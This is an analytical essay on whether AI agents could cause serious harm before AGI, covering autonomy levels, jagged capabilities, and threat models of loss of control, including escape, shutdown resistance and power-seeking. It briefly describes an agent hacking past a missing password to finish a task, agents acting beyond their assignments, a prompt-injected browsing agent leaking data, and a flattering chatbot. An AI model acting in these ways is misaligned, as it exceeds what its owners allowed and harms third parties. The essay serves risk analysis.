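# Could AI agents become dangerous before AI is fully general?

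## What "general", "narrow" and "autonomous" mean

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Companies sell agents that write software, operate web browsers and run office procedures, and some of these work for long stretches without anyone checking each step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more ambitious and more disputed idea, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether agents could do serious harm before AGI exists matters mainly for deciding when to act. Many people treat AGI as the point where the danger starts. If serious harm can come earlier, a government or company that waits for AGI will act too late. If it can't, most of the worry about today's agents should be treated as worry about ordinary software faults and crime.

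People who disagree about this often have different things in mind. They use "intelligent", "general" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, though a system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### Competence, generality and autonomy

Competence is how well a system does a given task. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it is competent. Autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step.

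AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, is extremely competent at predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, but it runs only when a scientist asks and can do nothing else. A robotic lawn mower has plenty of autonomy, since it can cut grass all afternoon while its owner is away, but it is neither clever nor versatile. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both competent and autonomous, though still not general. It could kill people, and a fault shared by a whole fleet could kill many. But because it could only drive, it could not rent a server, copy its software there or talk an engineer out of recalling it, so the risk of people permanently losing control of it would be negligible.

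"Narrow" means low in generality, and a narrow system may still be very strong. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), calls the pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. When a chatbot contributes to harm, a person usually takes the harmful action, for instance by running malicious code the chatbot wrote. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) contrasts this with agents, which can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website.

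The mechanism that turns a language model into an agent is simple. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve goals. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. For example, a user might ask an agent to find out why a website has become slow.

1. A program sends the user's goal to the model, along with a description of the tools on offer.
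2. The model produces text. This may include a plan, such as checking the server's logs first and the database second.
3. The text also contains either a final answer or a request for a tool call, here a command to open the log file.
4. The program runs the command and adds the result to everything the model has received so far.
5. The model processes the longer text and produces the next request, perhaps a different one from what the plan foresaw, because the log pointed elsewhere.

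The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. A single request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls, OpenAI notes, and one practical limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Another is reliability, since small errors compound over a long job. (Researchers track how long a job a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, as its time horizon.)

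Even inside this loop, the model only writes text, and a program executes what the text requests. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper on agents, therefore defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of the function call. In the website example, that step would come between the third and fourth stages. A developer can include it or leave it out without changing the model.

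### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates every level with the same task, a research report on how people in the United States use generative AI.

| Level | The user's role | How the report gets written | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. | Everything |
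| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide up a plan. The agent reads and summarises articles while the user analyses data. | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work. It asks the user which topics deserve more depth and whether its references are sound. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at obstacles, such as a login page, or at actions that need the user's consent. | Supply passwords, approve or refuse |
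| 5 | Observer | The agent finds sources, analyses data, works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report. | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The model and its tools are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent can run at level 1 and a fairly weak one can run at level 5 if its task is simple. This matters for whether AI could become dangerous before AGI, because it may be possible to make an agent more autonomous just by changing a setting, without the research and training that greater generality requires.

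The European Union's AI Act and the US standards agency NIST both describe autonomy as varying by degree. *Mind The Gap* calls this an error and objects to using levels at all, because a confirmation step either exists or doesn't. That seems right about any single tool call, but over a whole job a person may confirm three calls out of two hundred, and it is useful to be able to distinguish that from confirming none. The scale has a more serious weakness at level 4, where a bored user who clicks "approve" on everything is an approver in name only. Feng and colleagues themselves list this rubber-stamping as an open problem. They add that if one simple approval would let a level 4 agent do what a level 5 agent does, the two carry similar risks.

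An agent's level of autonomy also doesn't describe how much it can affect. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended for a year without harming anyone. Researchers therefore usually consider other properties alongside autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, divides agency into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, where efficacy is roughly the power to change one's surroundings. In practice, much of an agent's efficacy comes from its permissions, such as which files it can delete, whose money it can spend and whether it can reach the open internet.

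### Jagged capabilities

Today's language models fit neither end of the scale from narrow to general. One model can write software, answer medical questions, operate a browser and do research mathematics, so it would be odd to call it narrow, but it also fails at things most adults find easy. The management scholar Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the term "Jagged Frontier" in 2023, as he recalls in *The Shape of AI*, because AI does some work superbly and other work terribly, and people can't predict which from how hard the work seems to them. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives an early example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025). The leading models of 2024 got about half the answers right on a test of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

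Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put numbers on this. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

The result, *z*, shows how far the model is above or below the human average, in units that allow comparison between tasks. It is capped, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score does not dominate the rest. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a *z* of 1.99, roughly the top 3% of contestants. On a set of visual puzzles where the human average was 64.2%, the model scored 41%, which gives a *z* of −1.02, around the bottom 16%. The standard deviation of a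 model's *z* scores is its jaggedness index. A system equally good, or equally bad, at everything would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.50 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91, mostly because the newer model had caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to support a trend, and the mathematics baseline consists of strong contestants while the puzzle baseline does not, so the figures mainly illustrate the method.

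Raw benchmark scores can mislead. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench. Astra's abilities may be jagged, but without knowing how people do on AutomationBench, nobody can tell whether 41.4% is weak or strong by human standards. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. So at least some of the gaps in a jagged profile come from the software around the model, and a developer can close them without any further training.

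Toner gives several reasons to think the unevenness might last. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and much worse for business strategy or planning a child's summer. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which colleague to ring when the form doesn't work. Others involve opponents who try to trick the system, or require physical work. Morris and colleagues also expect the unevenness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system could overcome it by teaching itself. Given Toner's first reason, one would expect hacking to be among the skills that improve faster than others, because a computer can also check whether a break-in succeeded.

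It is less clear how jaggedness affects risk. Morris and colleagues picture general ability as a floor with spikes rising above it, and they think the right spikes could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI. They also suggest that a very jagged system may pose less risk of loss of control, because it still needs people to help with the things it does badly. Both claims are reasoned conjecture, and they call for research to test how jaggedness relates to real harm.

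### Why AGI has no agreed definition

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with tests adapted from those psychologists give people. On its scale, where 100% is AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with a zero on one of the ten abilities tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also compares systems with people across ten mental faculties, but describes several possible standards, from beating the median person on all ten to reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

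These definitions differ in whether they include autonomy, as well as in how high they set the threshold. OpenAI's includes it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the two families of definitions, points out that the psychological one does not, so a system that only answered questions could in principle meet it. An agent with one formidable skill, wide permissions and no supervision might meet neither definition.

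The release of GPT-6 Astra made the dispute public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society, a researchers' organisation, pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Specialists whom Musser interviewed disagreed just as much. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer the idea of AGI, thinks current models fall short because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

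So AGI is a poor warning sign even if danger does depend on generality, because informed people can disagree about whether a given model is AGI. Specific abilities are easier to define precisely, which is part of the appeal of capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt.

### Four grades of danger

"Dangerous" also needs defining, since it can refer to anything from a lost file to the end of human control over AI. We distinguish four grades of danger, which require different mixes of competence, generality and autonomy.

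Local damage stays with the agent's user or a single organisation, which can repair or absorb it. Toner recounts Project Vend, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a Claude model ran a small shop, stocked metal cubes at the request of staff and sold them at a loss. An agent that deletes a company's files does worse damage, but it is still local. Neither takes much skill, and local damage often happens because an agent is incompetent and has permissions it shouldn't have.

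When a person uses AI to cause large-scale damage, the harm is intentional and affects many people or organisations at once. The person supplies the purpose and can do whatever the model does badly. The AI must be competent at something harmful, such as finding flaws in software, but it does not need to be general. Autonomy mostly reduces the attacker's work.

An agent that causes large-scale damage nobody directed it to cause has no human attacker to make up for its weaknesses. It must be competent enough to get through the whole sequence, autonomous enough that nobody stops it on the way, and able to access systems beyond its owner's. It doesn't need a malicious goal, since it might do the damage in the course of an innocent task. This grade can overlap with deliberate misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to extort money from shops and it also disables a hospital, the extortion is deliberate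 misuse, but the damage to the hospital belongs in this grade.

Lasting loss of control means that people permanently lose the ability to reliably stop or correct an AI system. An agent might do enormous harm over a weekend without meeting this definition, if engineers shut it down on Monday. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats autonomy as a necessary condition. Other properties it identifies as relevant include the capacity to spread beyond the developer's own computers, resistance to shutdown, and situational awareness, meaning accurate information about what the system is and its circumstances. Researchers disagree most about how general an agent would need to be to keep evading people who are trying to regain control of it.

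## The view that danger comes before generality

People who expect AI to become dangerous before it becomes general give two main reasons. One is that a single skill can be dangerous if a system is good enough at it. The other is that people are handing control to systems that may be good at very little. The reasons often appear together, but either could be true without the other.

### The argument from skill

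A clear version of the argument from skill appears in Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from a publication that covers AI policy. Its reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI progress is jagged.
2. Some skills are enough on their own to cause harm on the scale of a whole society.
3. At least one of those skills will arrive before AI has caught up with people at everything else.
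4. So the first harms on that scale should come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

Transformer doesn't state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The premise is easy to take for granted. Suppose AI reaches human level in ten skills on ten different dates. AGI arrives only on the last date, while a harmful skill could arrive on any of them. Hacking is more likely than most skills to arrive early because a computer can check whether it succeeded.

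Transformer supports the second premise with examples. An expert with bad intentions who wants to make a new bioweapon needs a model with strong biological abilities, but the model doesn't need to be able to do unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. Carrying out large-scale cyberattacks and helping an amateur build a dirty bomb don't require general intelligence either.

This argument has a gap, because AGI requires only human-level ability, and a skill may not become dangerous until well above that level. The world has so far survived its many skilled virologists and hackers. If a model must be far better than any human hacker before it adds much to the damage human hackers do, AI could match people at everything else first. The best reply is that software can be copied. A model no better than one good expert can work for thousands of people at once, including people who could never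 have recruited an expert, so it may not need to be superhuman to increase the harm done. Transformer's dirty bomb example depends on this, since the amateur needs only ordinary expertise.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose mean estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The category includes weapons development, hacking, manipulation and self-proliferation, and generality isn't part of its definition. But respondents were free to assume that AGI would arrive by 2030, so the figure is weak evidence about whether danger would come before generality.

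### When things "get crazy"

Transformer ends with Helen Toner's proposal to ask "how crazy are things going to get, how soon?", which it shortens to "timelines till things get crazy". Toner, whose argument that AI will stay jagged supplies much of the first premise, finds it unhelpful to discuss when AGI will arrive because people measure it in such different ways.

The change makes the discussion harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks AGI is forty years away can reasonably ignore a debate about AGI, but may still have to admit that next year's models could make ransomware much worse. For people who reject the idea of AGI, Toner suggests asking what happens if AI keeps getting better.

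"Crazy" is even vaguer than "AGI", and Toner doesn't specify a metric. But the new question can be measured by real-world events, such as hospital closures or money stolen, so two people who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still check who was right.

Toner stops short of Transformer's conclusion and doesn't predict that the dangerous abilities will come first. In a talk about the order in which abilities arrive, Toner instead says that uneven progress greatly widens the range of possible futures. In some of them, AI becomes very good at defending computers or detecting outbreaks before it becomes very good at attacking, so a dangerous skill may do little damage when it appears. Toner advises pushing those defensive uses hard now, in case they otherwise end up among the things AI does badly. Attack and defence overlap much more in hacking, where both begin with finding the flaw,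 than in biology, where designing a pathogen doesn't produce a vaccine.

### Does the argument from skill cover only misuse?

Transformer's most frightening examples all involve a person who wants to do harm, because a system that is mediocre at everything except biology would need someone to rent the laboratory and hide from the police. The argument is therefore most convincing for deliberate large-scale damage. Transformer concedes that loss of control does depend on AGI.

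Transformer also gives two examples of how AI's skills can hurt people when nobody is misusing them. AI's language skills have upended the job market for translators. And GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users and agreed with them to an extreme degree, may have played a significant part in several suicides. Transformer acknowledges that these harms are far smaller than the catastrophes people usually argue about, and neither case involves an agent carrying out a long series of actions.

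*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, could make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would not come from a single act of misuse or a single accident, and it would be hard to trace to one superhuman skill. The scenario therefore supports the general view that danger can precede AGI more than it supports the argument from skill.

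An agent could also cause harm more directly, while doing its ordinary job. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a database, and the agent lacks the password but is good enough at hacking to get in anyway. No attacker is involved, and the agent needs little ability outside computing. If it breaks into a supplier's systems along the way, it harms people who never agreed to use it. So the argument can extend beyond misuse, at least for dangerous skills that agents have a reason to use at work. Hacking is one such skill, but most agents would have no reason to make pathogens.

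Several findings would count against the argument from skill:

- Models' abilities could level out, with the harmful ones no further ahead than the rest. This would remove the first premise.
- A model could become clearly superhuman at something like hacking, with many people having access to it for years, and losses could stay about where human criminals had kept them. That would suggest that something other than skill, perhaps motive or the ability to launder money, is what limits the damage.
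- Investigators of the first really large AI disaster could find that the system had needed to be good at many unrelated things.

### The argument from ceded control

"A toddler with a gun can still be deadly," Transformer remarks. As an illustration of the argument from skill, this is slightly off, because the toddler has no skill at all. The trouble is that somebody left a gun within reach. That is closer to the argument from ceded control:

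1. The harm a system can do depends on which actions are open to it, as well as on how well it chooses among them.
2. People decide which actions to open up, and they can open them to a system of any ability.
3. People do give wide permissions to agents whose judgement is unreliable.
4. So an agent of mediocre ability can do serious harm, and can do more of it than a brilliant system that only gives advice.

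*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for something like this view. All four authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The paper divides agents into five levels, according to how much of a program's behaviour its developers leave to the model. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model selects between branches that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, a "fully autonomous" agent writes new code and runs it.

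Mitchell and colleagues then collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys and news stories, listed 14 values that agents might help or harm, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. Agents become more helpful with autonomy, and accurate ones become more efficient, while some problems, such as bias, come mainly from the underlying model and are present at every level. They conclude, however, that risks to privacy, safety, security and flexibility increase with autonomy. An agent given access to a bank account to do the shopping could also empty the account. An agent that uses the same screens as its owner can delete files or spend money on a saved card without setting off any alarm, because the bank can't distinguish it from the owner. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block messages to outsiders. An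 agent that writes its own code might find a way around such restrictions that the developers never considered.

They recommend keeping agents semi-autonomous, with people retaining some control. They say AGI, if anyone builds it, should not be fully autonomous either.

Mitchell and colleagues reason carefully from descriptions of agents, but they do not compare how often agents at different levels actually cause harm. Their top level is also an imprecise marker of danger. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, but one confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems, may be unable to affect anything that matters. Mitchell and colleagues partly address this by specifying code "beyond predefined constraints", but much then depends on whether the constraints hold. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*,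 reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that can develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. Yet they also consider unsupervised autonomous weapons an existential threat even if the weapons only adapt to their surroundings, which suggests that the danger depends more on the weapons than on the level of autonomy.

Mitchell and colleagues use a case from 1980 as a warning that illustrates the same point. Computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The computers had negligible intelligence, but if they had had the authority to launch, a trivial fault could have started a nuclear war. *Trust and Cooperation* uses the term "super-power", as opposed to superintelligence,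 for the danger of a system well below human intelligence being in charge of something that could destroy humanity.

Nobody had given the computers that authority, though, and we might hope that people become more cautious as the stakes rise. The third premise is therefore the one to check, and in ordinary companies it looks sound. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reported that agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. If a person cleared to read patient records builds an agent, the agent can read them too, and it may expose them to another agent that lacks that clearance. This access reflects the creator's seniority, regardless of how reliable the agent is.

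### Agents and advisers

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) contrasts a cyber-defence agent that can disconnect computers and revoke passwords with an adviser that only recommends such steps. If both mistake a hospital's server for an intruder, the adviser's recommendation goes to an engineer, while the agent takes the server offline.

An engineer's review of an AI's recommendation is a safeguard if the engineer reads it critically. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that superhuman thinking is not dangerous by itself, but point out that a system that only produces text can still have great influence if people or software act on it. An adviser whose recommendations every central bank follows without question would be more powerful than a clumsy agent with a company credit card.

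They organise the factors behind a system's effective power, *P*, as follows:

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for delegated authority, *k* for coordination and links with other systems, and *η* for the surroundings, including any controls in place. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the function *F*, and they say that a system need not have every factor and that more of one does not always mean more risk. The formula is in effect a checklist, but it is a useful reminder that a benchmark score measures only *c*.

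### Does ceded control lead to anything beyond ordinary accidents?

A sceptic could accept all this and still be unconcerned, because ordinary software can also do serious damage and researchers don't treat it as a dangerous technology. A badly written backup script, for example, can wipe a company's files.

Unlike a script, which does what its author wrote, an agent chooses its actions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes agents that share a company's infrastructure, each with a written record of which resources are its own. The concern is with actions that an agent's permissions allow but its assignment doesn't cover, and that change something and set back another agent's work. Nobody has hacked these agents or told them to interfere with each other. Their permissions are broader than their jobs, so an agent can pick an action that no engineer thought to forbid. This is still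 an accident, but it is harder to prevent than a bug in a script, because there is no faulty line of code to find beforehand.

Handing control to AI agents also makes misuse easier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a browsing agent that comes across hidden instructions on a web page and begins sending private data to an attacker, though the agent's owner meant no harm. The attacker in effect gains the owner's permissions, and can do more harm when they are broader.

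The argument therefore covers harms that differ in kind from ordinary accidents, but whether those harms would be larger is a separate question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes ordinary malfunctions from losing control of agents that try to gain power. Systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm, Carlsmith writes, but that harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have". For example, an agent with access to one bank account can empty only that account. For such systems to cause large-scale damage, either someone must have given an agent large-scale powers, or many agents must fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the latter possible, because deployments that share a model may also share its errors. But they say that anyone predicting a cascade should explain what starts it, how it spreads and which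 safeguards fail, and that their own analysis does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, sets a stricter condition, holding that the dangers it describes require intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, all in the same system.

The usual reason for expecting an agent with modest permissions to seek more is instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of the thesis and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI would disempower humanity. If this is right, a poorly supervised agent is still dangerous, but it would not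 by default work against people.

However, an agent doesn't need to seek power in general to exceed its permissions. It only needs to be blocked once on an ordinary task and be able to get past the block. Permissions limit the damage an incompetent agent can do, but they limit an agent that is good at hacking much less, because it can break in to get permissions nobody granted. Such an agent would still be far from general.

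Ceded control has a clearer remedy than dangerous skills do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires and adjusting that access as the task changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, and tighter, more adjustable ones for hospitals and critical infrastructure. If companies did this consistently, the third premise would become false even if the models didn't change.

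The argument from ceded control is also the easier of the two to test. Researchers could give the same model narrow and then wide permissions, and separately give weaker and stronger models identical permissions. If the damage hardly changed with permissions, the argument would be wrong. The stronger claim, that mediocre agents can cause large-scale damage, would look doubtful if agents had real authority over payments and power grids for several years and no failure spread beyond a single organisation.

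### Power-intelligence

An agent can also extend its reach without breaking in. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve another's access, and that what an agent can achieve depends partly on the other agents it can influence.

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, defines danger in terms of this sort of influence. It argues that the usual concept of AGI picks out the wrong systems because it ignores how an agent's abilities and strategies can change when other agents are around. The paper proposes a formal model of "power-intelligence", which it defines, without reference to breadth of ability, as an agent's capacity to exert influence across a "resemblance class" of environments that contain several agents. A resemblance class is roughly a family of similar situations.

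For example, a system that proves theorems on an isolated computer might do better on almost any test of intelligence than a purchasing agent that bargains with hundreds of suppliers' agents and decides who gets paid first. But the purchasing agent would have more power-intelligence.

On this account, an agent with high power-intelligence is dangerous only if it is also in relationships that might give it an incentive to harm others. The paper examines competition, dependence and complementarity. The purchasing agent has a reason to treat its suppliers decently if it needs them to stay in business, but that reason is much weaker if they depend on it and it can easily replace them.

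Unlike both arguments, this captures how the same agent can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. But it may not avoid the question of generality, since influencing other agents in many kinds of situation could itself require broad ability. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes replacing AGI with a similar concept, "strategically superhuman" agents, which outperform the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The post notes that such an agent could be hopeless at Rubik's Cubes, because it could pay someone to solve them. But it would need skills such as predicting how people will behave, building coalitions and making plans that last for years. These skills fall well short of everything people can do, but they are still broad. The post also does not expect existential risk before agents match humans at these skills, so its position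 is closer to the view that catastrophe requires generality than its rejection of AGI suggests.

Developers would also struggle to score a model's power-intelligence until someone settles how to assess influence over AI agents. Researchers who study how AI influences people often ask whether the target knows about the attempt and how much choice the target keeps. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) points out that no comparable framework exists for AI agents, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to be aware of an attempt or to have a choice to lose. Power-intelligence would prove to be a useful concept if scores for it predicted which agents cause serious harm better than tests of general ability do.

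## The view that catastrophe requires general ability

Transformer doesn't explain why loss of control, unlike hacking or bioweapons, should depend on AGI, but a good reason is that loss of control has to last. A cyberattack can do all its damage in an hour, so arresting the attacker the next day hardly helps the victims. An AI system that escapes human control has to stay out of reach while engineers, companies and eventually armies try to stop it. They can freeze its money, cut the power to its servers, and try something else if that doesn't work. If the system is brilliant at hacking but careless with payments, investigators can use the payments to trace it.

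According to the weakest-link argument, an AI system that lacks even one of the skills it needs to cause a catastrophe will fail when it needs that skill, because people notice trouble and adapt to it.

### Knowledge and agency

A simple version of the view is that AI can threaten humanity's existence on its own only if it has both general knowledge and agency. General knowledge means training on material that covers much of the world, and agency means steering events towards a goal over a long period. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had superhuman agency within its game, but it was trained only on Go, so it was no more able to evade its owners than a self-driving car would be. Early chatbots were trained on much of the internet, but they pursued no goals between one question and the next. A system would also need some way to act on the world, such as an internet connection.

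Companies have since added agency by running language models in loops with tools. Today's agents have a fair amount of both knowledge and agency, and people haven't lost control of AI, so the two together are evidently not enough. A model can contain a lot of information about money laundering and still be unable to launder money while investigators are looking for it, so the argument works better if it is about competence rather than knowledge.

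Narrow AI with no agency would have its worst effects through people. It could make war between great powers more likely, flood elections with propaganda, or bring down a power grid that had come to depend on one system. Regulators and engineers have experience with problems like these, so there is some reason to expect them to cope. Permanent tyranny is harder to dismiss. A ruler who can automate surveillance and policing needs fewer loyal officials and soldiers, and the government controls the institutions that would normally correct it. This would be a catastrophe without general AI, although some people would still control the machines.

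### Which skills would a system need?

Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, makes a version of the weakest-link argument in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician on how AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

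Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, because a combination of them might kill nearly everyone infected, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, if it could get them manufactured without international monitors noticing.

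Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need to do four things:

- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough
- keep itself running after society had collapsed

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these four capabilities, but Vermeer accepts that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

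Extinction is a very demanding standard, though. A system that had taken permanent control could keep people alive to run the power stations, so it wouldn't need the fourth capability. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes the related point that an AI in control could wait as long as it liked before killing people. This is a good reply to Vermeer's last requirement, but it assumes that people have already lost control, which is the part that most needs explaining.

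The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities that bear more directly on loss of control, including autonomous planning, evading oversight, persuasion, hacking, AI research, and earning or seizing money and computing power. As of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw growing evidence of all these abilities but judged them insufficient for a loss of control.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, says that a dangerous system needs "the right mix of capabilities", not necessarily full generality, and that the danger also depends on the system's surroundings. Its example is a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, where even a very capable system could do nothing of interest. The same system would have many more options in a society where it could rent computers anonymously and impersonate people on video calls. So the view that catastrophe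 requires general ability is more plausible if "general" means competent at most of what a long conflict with people would involve, which is a lower bar than AGI.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each 95% likely to succeed, and failing at any step ends it. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same reasoning to explain results from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. The agents failed roughly as if they had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

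The 36% is an illustration, and the true figure for a real plan could be higher or lower. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Zhao also gave a small language model 100 chains of arithmetic, eight times each. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer input. Multiplying success rates from short tasks could therefore overestimate the chance that a long plan succeeds. But *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects evidence that reliability falls more slowly with length than simple multiplication predicts.

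An agent that is 95% reliable at twenty different things is already fairly general, so it is an odd illustration of the need for generality. An agent with more uneven skills might be 99% reliable at nineteen of them and 10% reliable at the last. Its chance of completing a plan that needs all twenty would be about 8%, almost entirely because of the one weak skill. If it lacked that skill altogether, its chance would be zero.

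Recovery from mistakes matters a lot too. If our first agent could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the whole plan about 95% of the time. Ord took the 2025 results as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from errors. If they become good at it, the argument will depend heavily on people catching a mistake before the agent fixes it.

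### Trying again

The obvious reply is that there may be many attempts. If five agents each have a 36% chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵ ≈ 0.89,

or about 89%. A defence that stops most attempts is not much comfort if one success is permanent.

But the attempts may well not be independent. Five copies of a model have the same weaknesses, and if the first fails because it can't deceive a bank, the other four will probably fail at the bank as well. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *s* be the average chance of success and *ρ* the correlation between attempts, and define *α* = *s*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *β* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then

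*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *n* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *n* − 1).

With five attempts and an average success rate of 36%, it gives these results:

| Correlation between attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 89% |
| 0.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 46% |
| 1 (all succeed or all fail) | 36% |

Nobody knows how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts to escape human control would be correlated, but on ordinary tasks the correlation is well above zero. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) accordingly treats repeated runs by one AI on one task as correlated. Using a different model each time would help, but perhaps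 not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

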